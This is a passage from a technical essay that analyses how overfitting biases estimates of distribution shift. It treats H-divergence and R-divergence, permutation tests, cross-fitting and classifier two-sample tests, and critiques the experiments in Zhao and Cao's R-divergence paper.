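The shrinkage is gone, but the estimate is now positive even if d = 0. With 50 cells and the numbers above, the expected estimate is 1 when there is no shift and 2 when d = 2, where the true divergence is 1.

### A training loss set against a fresh loss

Many people check for shift more simply, by comparing a deployed model's loss on its training data with its loss on new data. Overfitting inflates this gap. In the cell model, the expected training loss is s²(1 − k/m). A new patient from the same distribution varies around the true mean with variance s², and the model's prediction misses that mean by an error with variance s²/n, so the expected fresh loss is s²(1 + k/m). The gap between them is

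$$\frac{2s^2k}{m},$$

although nothing has changed between training and deployment. With 50 cells it is 4. A shift of d = 2 would add d², which is also 4, so a gap of that size could come entirely from overfitting or, with a very large training sample, entirely from shift.

*How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (Efron, 1986) defines the optimism of the training error as the true error minus the training error. The paper gives its expected value as 2pσ²/n for ordinary linear regression with p fitted coefficients, n data points and noise variance σ². The cell model's gap has the same formula, with k fitted numbers and m patients in place of p and n.

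*From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) gives a more general version, which holds for any fitting method under squared error:

$$\text{expected optimism}=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(y_i,\hat f(x_i)\bigr).$$

The covariance measures how much each label affects the model's prediction for it. In a cell of ten patients, each patient's label makes up a tenth of the prediction, so the covariance is s²/10, where s² is the noise variance. When the model interpolates, each prediction equals its label, so the covariance is s².

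Efron illustrates the effect with 100 field-goal attempts by a professional football player. A logistic regression with two coefficients predicted whether each kick would succeed from its distance, and it was wrong on 31 of the 100. Efron estimated the optimism at only 1.2 percentage points. With a random 20 of the kicks, the estimate rose to 6.6 points. He also simulated 100 datasets of 20 observations each, for which he could calculate the true error. The true error averaged 34.2%, and the training error averaged 25.4%. Comparing these two numbers to detect shift would show a rise in error of nearly nine points, even though the population had not changed.

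Subtracting the expected optimism corrects the gap only on average. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) fits a curve with five coefficients to 20 points with noise variance 2. The training error is 1.99 and the true error is 2.40, so the actual optimism is 0.41, but the formula for expected optimism gives 1. In this sample, the correction would turn an apparent rise of 0.41 into an apparent fall of 0.59. In Efron's simulation, the estimated optimism was close to right on average but had a correlation of −0.84 with the actual optimism of each dataset.

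The formula also assumes that the new cases have the same inputs as the training cases. In deployment the inputs are new, and the fitted model usually does worse on them. For linear regression under normal theory, *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* reports a result by Rosset and Tibshirani that replaces the factor 2 with 2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1). With p = 50 coefficients and n = 100 data points, the factor is about 3.

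A gap between training loss and fresh loss therefore has several possible causes. Schmidt (2025), in *Testing for Overfitting*, names three: an unlucky fresh sample, overfitting and distribution shift. For losses between 0 and 1, he limits the role of luck with a bound. If the training loss is within ε/2 of the expected risk and the m′ fresh examples come from the training distribution, the two losses differ by more than ε with probability at most

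$$2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\varepsilon^2m'}{2}\Bigr).$$

If both assumptions hold, a gap above 0.1 has a probability of at most 1.3% with 1,000 fresh examples. Such a gap is good evidence that one of the assumptions is false, but it does not show which. Testing the model on held-out patients from the old site would distinguish overfitting from shift.

### Searching for the largest difference

Overfitting inflates the estimate of L-divergence, the largest gap between any model's risk on p and its risk on q. Even if each model's expected risk is the same on p as on q, the empirical gaps vary by chance, and the estimate is the largest of them.

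If two identical hospitals each supply ten films to the 1,024 models that label films by coin flip, every model has an expected error of 50% at both hospitals, so the true L-divergence is zero. The difference between a typical model's two measured error rates has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and the largest difference among the 1,024 models averages 73 points.

In the extreme case, a network can memorise every film, so some setting of its weights labels all the old films correctly and all the new ones wrongly. The empirical L-divergence is then 1, its maximum, for any two samples of distinct films.

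The cell model gives an intermediate case. Suppose every cell's true mean is 0 at both sites, and the model may predict any number from −2 to 2. The risk gap is linear in each prediction, so the search sets every prediction to −2 or 2, depending on which site's patients happened to have the higher average in that cell. With 50 cells, normal noise and the same m and s² as before, the largest gap averages about 7.

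Estimating L-divergence requires this search. In an experiment on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, Zhao and Cao list a gap of 0.13 for L-divergence between two sets of 200 images, but this is the gap for one arbitrary model. The model they fitted to both sets together belongs to the same class and has a gap of 44.5, so the empirical L-divergence is at least 44.5.

Domain classifiers have the same upward bias. A domain classifier learns to tell whether an example came from p or q, and its accuracy measures how different they are. If p = q, its expected accuracy on fresh examples is 50%. But a network that memorises its training examples gets 100% of them right, which makes the two distributions look completely separate. The classifier two-sample tests in Zhao and Cao's comparison avoid this by training on one part of the data and scoring on another.

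### Which way the error goes

All these errors arise because taking the minimum or maximum of empirical estimates can bias the result. For a model fixed in advance, the empirical risk equals the true risk on average. The lowest empirical risk in the class is never above that of any fixed model, so its average is at most H(p). Similarly, the average of an empirical maximum is at least the true maximum. The direction of the error in a discrepancy depends on whether the procedure minimises or maximises, and on which data it uses to score the result.

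The table gives the expected estimates for the cell model with 50 cells, 100 patients from each site and s² = 4. For the shift of d = 2, the cell means are −1 at the old site and 1 at the new one.

| Estimate | Scored on | No shift (true value 0) | Shift of d = 2 | True value for that shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-divergence (Jensen), m examples in the mixture | the data used for fitting | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
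| H-divergence (Jensen), all 2m examples in the mixture | the data used for fitting | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Risk gap of the old site's model | its training data and new data | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Risk gap of the old site's model | held-out old data and new data | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| L-divergence, predictions from −2 to 2 | the data used for the search | 7.0 | 10.1 | 8 |

The first row understates the shift because the three minimised losses are too low by the same proportion. In the second row, the mixture loss is less distorted than the losses subtracted from it. In the third, overfitting widens the gap by lowering the loss at the old site and raising it at the new one.

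### Bias and test power

These errors matter when someone uses the estimate as a measurement. If a hospital refits its model whenever the estimated H-divergence exceeds 0.6, it will usually miss a true divergence of 1 with 50 cells, because the estimate averages 0.5.

A permutation test is less vulnerable to overfitting because it compares the estimate only with estimates from shuffled data. If the analyst repeats the whole procedure on each shuffle, including the fitting, every shuffled estimate has the same bias as the real one would have without a shift. Adding a constant to all the estimates, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change their ranks, so the false alarm rate stays at its chosen level, as it does for any statistic. The repeated fitting takes a lot of computation, since a test of H-divergence with 100 shuffles involves about 300 fitted models.

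What determines power is the size of the signal relative to the noise. In the cell model with normal noise, the standard deviation of the m-example estimate without a shift works out at

$$s^2\sqrt{\frac{1-k^2/m^2}{m}}.$$

Going from 10 cells to 50 lowers the expected estimate for d = 2 by 44%, from 0.9 to 0.5, but lowers the standard deviation only from 0.40 to 0.35. The expected estimate therefore drops from about 2.3 standard deviations to 1.4, so shrinkage does reduce the test's power here. The test would have lost no power if the standard deviation had also fallen by 44%.

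The estimate from all 2m examples makes a better test in this model, even though it gives positive values when there is no shift. With 10 cells, the shift raises its average by 1, which is about 11 times its standard deviation of 0.09 without a shift. Shuffling removes the bias without the extra randomness of the coin flips, which can remove bias from the estimate but make the test worse. Zhao and colleagues report that performance got worse in practice when they used all the data, so the advantage does not carry over to every model.

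In the MNIST experiment, a small estimate did not reduce the test's power. Zhao and Cao used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The models fitted separately to the two sets had losses of 111.7 and 118.9, and the model fitted to both had losses of 144.1 on the first set and 99.6 on the second. From these losses, the Jensen form with all the data in the mixture would be about 6.5, compared with an R-divergence of 44.5. Yet with samples of the same size, the tests based on H-divergence and R-divergence both had a power of 100%, while the best of the six other methods had 55.5%.

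The losses are also poor evidence of overfitting. On the second set, the model fitted to that set alone had a higher loss (118.9) than the model fitted to both sets (99.6). This would be impossible if 118.9 were the lowest loss that any model in the class could reach on the same images. Either training stopped short of the minimum or the two losses come from different images.

H-divergence had less power than R-divergence in harder comparisons. On HIGGS, a particle physics dataset, Zhao and Cao report that H-divergence had a power of 24% with 1,000 examples per sample, 68.5% with 3,000 and 100% with 8,000, while R-divergence had 100% at all three sizes. On CIFAR10 photographs and corrupted copies of them, the power of H-divergence with a standard image classifier, ResNet18, rose from 11.6% with 1,000 examples to 62.2% with 5,000. Zhao and Cao attribute the lower power to overfitting. The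 results fit that explanation, but almost any useful test gains power with more data, and R-divergence measures a different quantity. A sharper check would hold the data fixed and vary the model's flexibility, as the cell model does with k.

Shuffling no longer helps when the network interpolates. If it can fit any sample exactly, all the losses are zero in the real data and in every shuffle. With 999 shuffles, all 999 estimates tie with the real one, so the p-value is 1,000/1,000 and the test never detects a shift. A domain classifier that memorises its training examples and is scored on them fails in the same way, because its accuracy is 100% on the real split and on every shuffled one.

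## R-divergence: fitting one model to both samples

Zhao and Cao fit a single model to both samples together and compare its average loss on each, to avoid the shrinkage that affects H-divergence. They expect this model to overfit neither sample, which is true for some models. But a more flexible model can overfit both samples at once, and the estimate then misses the shift as completely as H-divergence does.

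### The estimator and its permutation test

The procedure starts with N examples from each distribution.

1. Merge the two samples into one set of 2N examples.
2. Fit one model, $\hat h_u$, by minimising the average loss on the merged set.
3. Compute the model's average loss on the N old examples and on the N new ones.
4. Take the absolute difference:

$$\hat D_R=\bigl\lvert\hat\epsilon_{\hat p}(\hat h_u)-\hat\epsilon_{\hat q}(\hat h_u)\bigr\rvert.$$

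Zhao and Cao test for a shift by comparing the estimate from the real split of the data with the estimates from 99 random splits. They raise an alarm if the real estimate is among the five largest of the 100. The real split counts as one of the 100, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

Shuffling moves examples from one sample to the other but leaves the merged set unchanged. A procedure that finds the exact minimum would return the same model for every split, so one fit is enough. Zhao and Cao's pseudocode computes a new estimate for each shuffle and does not specify whether the network is trained again. Retraining from random starting weights would give a slightly different model each time, but the test would be valid either way. Fitting only once greatly reduces the training needed, since a test of H-divergence with 100 shuffles needs about 300 models.

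With a single fit, the test becomes the two-sided version of the permutation test on eight losses. In that example the old patients had to be held out, because a model fitted only to the old site would have misleadingly low losses on the patients it was fitted to. Here the model is fitted to both groups equally, so their losses are exchangeable when p = q, even though no data are held out. The training procedure must also treat the groups alike, which requires mixing the order of the examples. A network trained on all the old examples first and all the new ones last may end up with lower losses on the new ones.

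The same symmetry limits how large the estimate can be when there is no shift. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and C. Given the merged data and the fitted model, the 2N losses are a fixed list, and if p = q, every division of the list into two halves is equally likely. Hoeffding's inequality, which also covers draws without replacement, then gives

$$\Pr\bigl[\hat D_R\ge t\bigr]\le 2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{t^2N}{2C^2}\Bigr).$$

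With C = 1 and 1,000 examples per sample, the probability of an R-divergence estimate of 0.1 or more when there is no shift is at most 1.3%. This bound holds however flexible the model is, even if it overfits.

### Does the pooled model avoid overfitting?

Zhao and Cao's argument that R-divergence will not miss a shift has three steps:

1. The pooled model has to fit both samples, so if they differ, it cannot fit either one exactly.
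2. Its losses on the two samples therefore stay above zero.
3. The gap between the losses therefore survives, and the estimate shows the shift.

The first step fails for a sufficiently flexible model, since a network that can memorise all 2N examples in the merged set will have zero loss on them. The third step does not follow from the second, because two positive losses can be equal.

Zhao and Cao also write that the datasets for fitting and scoring "are not the same and partially overlap". The datasets do differ, but every example the procedure scores was also used for fitting, so pooling the samples does not replace held-out data.

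We can use the cell model to see how much of the gap remains. Each site again has m patients split evenly among k cells, with n = m/k per cell, and the model predicts one number for each cell. The cell means are now the same at both sites, but the noise variance is 1 at the old site and 4 at the new one. The true R-divergence is 3.

In each cell, the pooled model predicts the midpoint between the two sites' averages, $\bar y_p$ and $\bar y_q$. For the patients of either site, the sum of squared errors is

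$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-\bar y_{\text{site}}\bigr)^2+\frac n4\bigl(\bar y_p-\bar y_q\bigr)^2.$$

The second term is the same for both sites, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. What remains is the difference between the losses of two separately fitted models. From the earlier result for such models, the expected signed gap is

$$4\Bigl(1-\frac km\Bigr)-1\Bigl(1-\frac km\Bigr)=3\Bigl(1-\frac km\Bigr).$$

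This is the same proportional shrinkage as for H-divergence. With m = 100, the expected values are as follows.

| Cells | Patients per cell | Loss at the old site | Loss at the new site | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 from each site | 1.03 | 3.73 | 2.70 |
| 25 | 4 from each site | 1.06 | 3.31 | 2.25 |
| 50 | 2 from each site | 1.13 | 2.63 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1 from each site | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
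| 200 | 1 in total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 cells, both losses are well above zero, but the gap between them is zero in every sample because the two patients in a cell are equally far from their midpoint. Swapping the two patients leaves the gap at zero, so a permutation test that shuffles patients within cells can never detect the shift. With 200 cells, the model fits every point in the merged set exactly.

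The shrinkage also reduces the test's power before the gap reaches zero. With normal noise, the expected gap is 4.9 times its standard deviation for 10 cells and 3.6 times for 50.

Pooling gives no protection either if the two sites' patients fall into different cells. The pooled model is then effectively two separate models, each fitting its own site's sample as closely as it would alone. A flexible network could do much the same with two visibly different sets of images.

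There are cases where Zhao and Cao's argument works. Take a linear regression with k coefficients in place of the cells, and suppose the inputs follow the same distribution at both sites and the same coefficients are correct at both. A patient's own label has an average weight of k/2m in the pooled model's prediction for that patient. The patient's own noise therefore remains in the error with a weight of about 1 − k/2m. The noise from the other patients contributes almost equally to the losses at both sites and nearly cancels. The expected gap is about

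$$3\Bigl(1-\frac{k}{2m}\Bigr)^2.$$

With 100 coefficients and 100 patients per site, the expected gap is 0.75, a quarter of the true R-divergence. H-divergence would give zero, although the true value of its min form is 1.5, because each of its three models has as many coefficients as patients and interpolates its sample. With 150 coefficients the expected gap falls to 0.19, and with 200 the pooled model interpolates too.

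Pooling can therefore help when the model fits either sample alone but not both together, though it doesn't always, as the row with 100 cells shows.

Real classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, a loss that never reaches zero. When a network has nearly memorised the data, its losses still differ slightly, and the permutation test compares the gap only with gaps from shuffled data. The test can therefore retain some power even when the estimate is far too small to be a useful measurement.

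### What the error bounds allow

Zhao and Cao's main theorem assumes that no loss exceeds c in absolute value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\lvert D_R-\hat D_R\rvert\le 2D_L+2R(\hat p)+2R(\hat q)+12c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(8/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The two R terms are Rademacher complexities. For simple classes, they and the last term shrink to zero as N grows. The first term, twice the L-divergence, does not depend on N.

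A procedure that ignored the data and always returned zero would satisfy this bound. R-divergence is at most $D_L$, so an estimate of zero is wrong by at most $D_L$, and the theorem allows an error of $2D_L$.

The term comes from a shortcut in the proof. The true R-divergence uses the risk gap of the best pooled model, and the estimate uses the gap of the fitted model. The proof bounds each gap by $D_L$ and adds the bounds, which doesn't account for any similarity between the two models. Both gaps lie between 0 and $D_L$, so they cannot differ by more than $D_L$, and the factor of 2 is unnecessary.

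Without further assumptions, the rest of the term cannot be dropped. In the earlier example with three diagnoses, "pneumonia" and "bronchitis" tied for the lowest risk on the mixture, with risk gaps of 0 and 0.4 between the sites. Fitting selects whichever of the two is more common in the merged sample. About half of all samples would therefore give an estimate near 0 and the other half near 0.4, however large the samples were. The L-divergence in that example is 0.4, so the error can remain as large as $D_L$. If the class is simple and a single model is clearly best for the mixture, the fitted model approaches it, and the estimate converges to the R-divergence.

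Zhao and Cao offer a bound without the L-divergence, but it applies only if $D_L$ is no larger than the pooled model's excess risk, which is the fitted model's expected risk on the mixture minus the lowest achievable risk. For classes simple enough for the bound to be useful, the excess risk goes to zero as the samples grow. Any fixed shift with a positive $D_L$ will eventually violate the condition, so the bound cannot support their conclusion that the estimator converges uniformly. They also state that the estimate converges to $D_L+D_R$, but their corollary gives only an upper limit of $2D_L+D_R$.

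The paper's bounds are loose even without a shift. For losses between 0 and 1, 1,000 examples per sample and 95% confidence, the last term of the error bound alone is 0.85, although the error can never exceed 1. The argument from random halves gives a limit of 0.086 at the same confidence. The paper's bound on the standard deviation of the estimate starts with $34c/\sqrt N$. The standard deviation of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, and this term stays above that until N reaches 4,624.

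For deep networks, Zhao and Cao replace the complexities with a term that includes the product of all the weight matrices' norms. With 18 layers, a norm of 2 for each matrix and 5,000 examples, this term is about 89,000, even if its other constants equal 1. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect R-divergence to detect a shift with a realistic network, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

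### Test power in the experiments

Zhao and Cao measure test power at a 5% significance level, using 100 pairs of samples by default. For their low-dimensional data they use kernel density estimation, which models a distribution by placing a small bump at each data point. On HIGGS with 1,000 examples per sample, R-divergence had a power of 100%, H-divergence 24%, and the six other methods between 8% and 13%. R-divergence stayed at 100% for all six sample sizes up to 10,000. The paper gives the average power of H-divergence over these sizes as 84.7%, but the six listed values average 70.6%, so the error understates the advantage of R-divergence.

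For images with labels, the model is a classifier. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Over the six pairs of styles, R-divergence had an average power of 84.9% and H-divergence 71.4%. R-divergence reached 100% on each of the three pairs that included art paintings, but only 58.9% on cartoons against sketches and 52.7% on cartoons against photographs. H-divergence did slightly worse on these two pairs, at 48.2% and 44.8%, but the differences were no larger than the reported standard errors. R-divergence compares one classifier's loss on the two samples, and that loss can be the same even when the styles look nothing alike.

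R-divergence had a power of 100% in a comparison of MNIST digits with a version in which colour is a misleading clue to the digit. H-divergence had a power of 95.1%, and the best of the other methods had 63.1%.

Zhao and Cao also compared CIFAR10 with a corrupted copy, using four network designs. The table gives the power of H-divergence first and R-divergence second.

| Examples per sample | ResNet18 | SENet | ConvNeXt | ViT |
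|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.6% / 25.2% | 20.1% / 29.6% | 18.6% / 32.2% | 11.9% / 21.1% |
| 5,000 | 62.2% / 74.8% | 47.8% / 79.0% | 77.8% / 84.4% | 49.2% / 65.1% |
| 10,000 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

ViT, the only transformer of the four, had the lowest power with R-divergence at the two smaller sizes. Zhao and Cao suggest that transformers rely more on shapes, which the corruption leaves mostly intact, and that the other networks rely more on texture.

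Another experiment applied four kinds of corruption to CIFAR10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, at levels of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. R-divergence had higher power in 19 of the 32 comparisons, by 2 to 15 percentage points, and tied in the other 13. The sample sizes are uncertain because the text of the Zhao and Cao paper gives 5,000 examples per sample for CIFAR10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, while the table of results reverses these numbers. The published conference version contains the same contradiction. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper whether power was higher on ImageNet because the samples were larger or even though they were smaller.

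At the 0.5% corruption level, both methods had a power of exactly zero for every kind of corruption on both datasets. Yet a permutation test at the 5% significance level should raise an alarm about five times in 100 even on identical distributions, if few estimates tie. The probability of no alarms in 100 such trials is 0.6%, and it happened in all 16 entries. Ties could explain this if the network had memorised everything, but the same tests detected up to 82% of shifts at the 1% corruption level. The test in this experiment may not have worked quite as the paper describes.

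### Why did R-divergence score higher?

R-divergence had at least as much power as H-divergence in all of these comparisons. Zhao and Cao attribute this to less overfitting, but the experiments change several things at once.

R-divergence fits its model to 2N examples, while H-divergence fits each of its three models to only N. H-divergence also selects its mixture sample by coin flips, which adds random variation. A version of H-divergence that used all the data for the mixture would have been a useful control, although Zhao and colleagues found that it performed worse in their tests.

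The two measures also respond to different shifts. Corruption makes images harder to classify, and R-divergence measures changes in difficulty. The Jensen form of H-divergence can be zero for such a change. The results may therefore partly reflect which shifts Zhao and Cao chose. In case A, the average moves but the difficulty stays the same, so R-divergence is zero and H-divergence is not. An experiment on shifts of that kind could well reverse the ranking.

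The choice of settings also matters. According to the review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), Zhao and colleagues used a family of H-divergences with an adjustable exponent in their benchmarks. They tuned the exponent and the type of model on training data and measured power on test data. Zhao and Cao report following this set-up, using half of each dataset for tuning and half for measuring power.

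The MNIST results for H-divergence and six other methods in the R-divergence paper match those of Zhao and colleagues digit for digit, including the standard errors, at all five sample sizes. This suggests that the published numbers were copied and only R-divergence was run. Copying is a reasonable way to save computing time, but any unnoticed difference between the two implementations would then affect only one side of the comparison.

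To support their explanation, Zhao and Cao list three gaps from the MNIST experiment with 200 images per sample: 0.13 for L-divergence, 7.18 for H-divergence and 44.47 for R-divergence. They take the largest gap as a sign that R-divergence overfits less. But 7.18 is the difference between the losses of two separately fitted models. It isn't an H-divergence, because the calculation leaves out the mixture, on which H-divergence depends. Calculated from the losses in the same table, H-divergence would be 6.5 in its Jensen form with all the data in the mixture, and 10.1 in its min form.

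The 0.13 is the gap between one arbitrary model's losses on the two samples, and is not an L-divergence either. That model's loss was about 713 on both samples, roughly five to seven times the pooled model's loss.

Even with the right figures, the comparison would provide little information about overfitting. The three measures have different definitions and true values, so a larger estimate is not necessarily more accurate. Measuring overfitting requires each model's loss on both fresh images and the images used to fit it, which the table does not include.

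### The missing false alarm rates

Zhao and Cao tested power on pairs of samples from different distributions, and they report no false alarm rates for p = q. Zhao and colleagues also report only power, on the grounds that permutation tests provably have the chosen false alarm rate. This guarantee holds for any sample size, and *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), a paper on another family of two-sample tests, relies on it too.

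But the guarantee holds only if the program implements the procedure correctly. A program might train the network on the old and new examples in a fixed order and then reuse that one network for all the shuffles. The real gap would then tend to exceed the shuffled ones even without a shift, and the test would raise too many false alarms. In an experiment where every pair of samples comes from different distributions, this error would look like high power, because even a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

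The HIGGS result most needs this check. With 1,000 examples, seven other methods had a power of 24% or less, while R-divergence detected the difference every time. It may be well suited to these data. Drawing both samples from the same distribution and counting the false alarms would show whether the test was working properly, with little extra work.

### Sorting mislabelled images by loss

Zhao and Cao also apply R-divergence to training data with wrong labels. They changed 20% of the labels in the CIFAR10 training set, either to a random other class or to one particular other class. The method then has four steps:

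1. Train a ResNet18 on the whole set, including the wrong labels.
2. In each batch of 128 images, compute this network's loss on every image.
3. Treat the images with the highest losses as mislabelled. Their share, γ, is a setting that the user chooses.
4. Retrain the network to lower its loss on the remaining images and raise its loss on those it treats as mislabelled.

The first network serves as the pooled model because the training set mixes correctly and wrongly labelled images. For a fixed γ, the method maximises R-divergence by sorting the images by loss, which gives the split with the largest possible gap in loss between the two groups.

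Retraining improved accuracy on clean test images when γ was between 0.2 and 0.5. The best value was about 0.4, twice the true share of wrong labels. Zhao and Cao see a practical advantage in this, because a user needs only a rough guess of how many labels are wrong. At the best value, at least half of the images treated as mislabelled had correct labels.

These results support sorting by loss as a way to find suspicious labels, but they do not test R-divergence as a measure of shift. Even if every label were correct, the method would set aside a share γ of the images and find a gap between the groups, because it creates the groups by sorting the images by loss. The size of the gap was also a poor guide to accuracy. Raising γ made the gap smaller, and the most accurate networks were not the ones with the largest gaps.

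The study does offer a hint about overfitting. Accuracy improved when the gap was around 0.0015. If that number is an ordinary average of cross-entropy losses, the first network had almost memorised the wrong labels, because any label it gave a probability below 10% would have a loss above 2.3. The ranking of the losses would then have been informative even though the losses themselves were close to zero. This fits the earlier point that a nearly interpolating network can be useful for ranking even when it is useless for measuring.

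### Later results from the same authors

A year later, Zhilin Zhao, Longbing Cao and colleagues returned to R-divergence in *Revealing Distribution Discrepancy by Sampling Transfer in Unlabeled Data* (2024), comparing it with a new measure, Importance Divergence. This time they included pairs of samples from the same distribution. They drew two samples of 1,000 from the training data and one from the test data, and checked how well each measure separated the matching pairs from the shifted ones. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random shifted pair a higher value than a random matching pair. A measure that gave equally high values to both kinds of pair would score 50%.

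R-divergence scored 100% for CIFAR10 against each of ten other datasets. One of these was CIFAR10.1, a separate set of images of the same ten classes, on which accuracy was 73.4%. R-divergence also scored 100% when the training data was one style from PACS and the test data was the other three combined. It separated clean CIFAR10 images from noisy ones almost perfectly at every noise level from 0.1 to 0.9.

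Zhao, Cao and colleagues regard this as a weakness. They call R-divergence "extremely sensitive to data variation" and argue that its scores do not indicate whether a trained model is still usable on the new data. They also object that it needs labels for both samples or for neither, while in a typical deployment only the training data has labels.

The objection about labels is sound, but the one about sensitivity is weaker, because the AUROC measures how reliably the estimates differ, not by how much. With 1,000 examples, even a small rise in loss can be detected every time. CIFAR10.1 might well have had a small R-divergence and random noise a large one, and the AUROC would be 100% for both. Judging whether the measure reflects a model's usefulness would require comparing the estimates themselves with the change in accuracy.

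One result conflicts with the original claim that H-divergence suffers more from overfitting. For ImageNet against Open Images, another large photograph collection, H-divergence scored 100% with both networks tested, while R-divergence scored 94.6% with one and 92.6% with the other. However, the R-divergence scores are identical to those listed for a method based on maximum mean discrepancy, so they may be a copying error.

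The matching pairs in this study give only limited reassurance about false alarms. An AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not give the false alarm rate of a 5% test. Both samples in a matching pair also came from the training data. The paper does not explain how it adapted R-divergence to unlabeled test samples. If the losses came from a network already trained on the full training set, overfitting would lower them for both samples in a matching pair but for only one in a shifted pair. The scores would then be high even if the training and test distributions were the same.

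## Scoring on unseen data and what it costs

Overfitting lowers a model's loss only on the examples used to fit it. In sample splitting, the analyst therefore divides each sample at random, fits the models on one part and computes their losses on the other. For a given fitted model, the average loss on the second part is an unbiased estimate of its expected risk. However, splitting leaves less data for both fitting and scoring.

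### R-divergence and H-divergence after a split

In the cell model for R-divergence, the cell means are the same at both sites, the noise variances are 1 and 4, and the true value is 3. Suppose the analyst fits the pooled model on m′ patients from each site and scores it on the others. The prediction for each cell misses the true mean by a random error, which adds 5k/4m′ to the expected loss at both sites. The expected gap is therefore

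$$\Bigl(4+\frac{5k}{4m'}\Bigr)-\Bigl(1+\frac{5k}{4m'}\Bigr)=3.$$

With 50 cells and each site's 100 patients split in half, the expected losses are 5.25 and 2.25. Without the split, the expected gap is only 1.5.

Splitting does not remove the bias from H-divergence. Its definition uses the best possible models, and a model fitted to m′ examples has a higher risk than the best one. In the cell model, the expected loss on fresh data is too high by the factor 1 + k/m′ for each of the three models, so

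$$\mathbb E\,\hat D_{\text{Jensen}}=\frac{d^2}{4}\Bigl(1+\frac{k}{m'}\Bigr).$$

With d = 2, 25 cells and 100 patients per site, the true value is 1. The estimate averages 0.75 without a split and 1.5 with half the patients held out. The held-out estimate still averages zero when there is no shift, if all three models are fitted to equally many examples. If the mixture model is instead fitted to all 2m′ fitting examples, the expected estimate is d²/4 − s²k/(2m′). With s² = 4, that is 0 when d = 2 and −1 when there is no shift.

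### The loss of power, and cross-fitting

Splitting the data leaves fewer losses to average, so the test can be weaker even though the estimate is unbiased. Cross-fitting recovers much of the lost power. The analyst fits on the first half and scores on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two results, so that every patient contributes a held-out loss.

The table compares the methods for R-divergence in the cell model, with normal noise and 100 patients per site. The last column is the expected gap divided by its standard deviation.

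| Cells | Method | Expected gap | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | fit and score on everyone | 2.70 | 0.55 | 4.9 |
| 10 | fit on half, score on half | 3 | 0.88 | 3.4 |
| 10 | cross-fitting with two halves | 3 | 0.64 | 4.7 |
| 50 | fit and score on everyone | 1.50 | 0.41 | 3.6 |
| 50 | fit on half, score on half | 3 | 1.09 | 2.8 |
| 50 | cross-fitting with two halves | 3 | 0.82 | 3.6 |

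With 50 cells, the cross-fitted gap is exactly twice the in-sample gap in every dataset, so cross-fitting corrects the size of the estimate without changing how the datasets rank.

More folds leave more data for each fit. *AICO* (2025), a paper on testing which inputs matter to a model, found five folds enough for high power. It also warns of a "split lottery", in which an unlucky division of the data decides the result. *Testing independence and conditional independence in high dimensions via coordinatewise Gaussianization* (2025) shows the same problem in experiments with a different kind of test, whose power depended on the random split with 100 observations but hardly at all with 200. Another remedy is to repeat the split many times and combine the p-values, as *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) does.

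After a single split, the analyst only has to keep the fitted model and shuffle the site names among the held-out losses to run the permutation test. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) proves for its own learned statistic that this keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level however poor the fit is; a poor fit only reduces the test's power.

With cross-fitting, shuffling the site names within each fold is valid without refitting if the model was fitted without using those names, as the pooled model for R-divergence is. A classifier trained to tell the sites apart uses the names, so this reasoning doesn't cover it. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) recommends cross-fitting for such classifiers because it leaves more data for training, but the paper's guarantee requires the learning procedure to be stable, meaning that small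 changes in the training data barely change the fitted model.

Tuning can undo the benefit of a split. If an analyst tries several network sizes and keeps the one with the lowest held-out loss, the held-out data have helped choose the model. Schmidt points out that this is the same problem as scoring on training data. All tuning therefore has to use only the fitting part of the data.

### The classifier two-sample test

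Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn the domain classifier into a test that needs no task labels. They pool and shuffle the two samples, train the classifier on one part to tell p from q, and compute its accuracy on the rest.

If p = q, the number of correct answers among n held-out examples follows a binomial distribution with success probability ½. The accuracy is then approximately normal, with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). Suppose two hospitals supply 100 films each, and the analyst holds out 100 of the 200. If the classifier gets 60 right, the accuracy is two standard deviations above ½. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.023 and the exact binomial gives 0.028, so the test rejects p = q at the 5% level.

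With only 20 held-out films, the same accuracy means 12 correct answers and a p-value of 0.25. An alarm would take 15 correct answers out of 20. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power when the classifier's expected accuracy is ½ + ε:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt n-\tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For an expected accuracy of 60%, the power is 22% with 20 held-out films, 64% with 100 and 89% with 200. Holding out more films raises n but leaves fewer for training, which lowers ε.

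The test can work on small samples if the difference is obvious. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used it to separate conference papers by topic, such as neuroscience and deep learning. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, its power at the 1% significance level was 100% on all five pairs of topics.

High accuracy does not show that the difference matters to the deployed model. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab used classifiers to distinguish real photographs from computer-generated ones, the classifiers were almost perfect whether or not the generated images looked realistic. They detected faint checkerboard patterns in the pixels of the generated images.

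### Learned kernels

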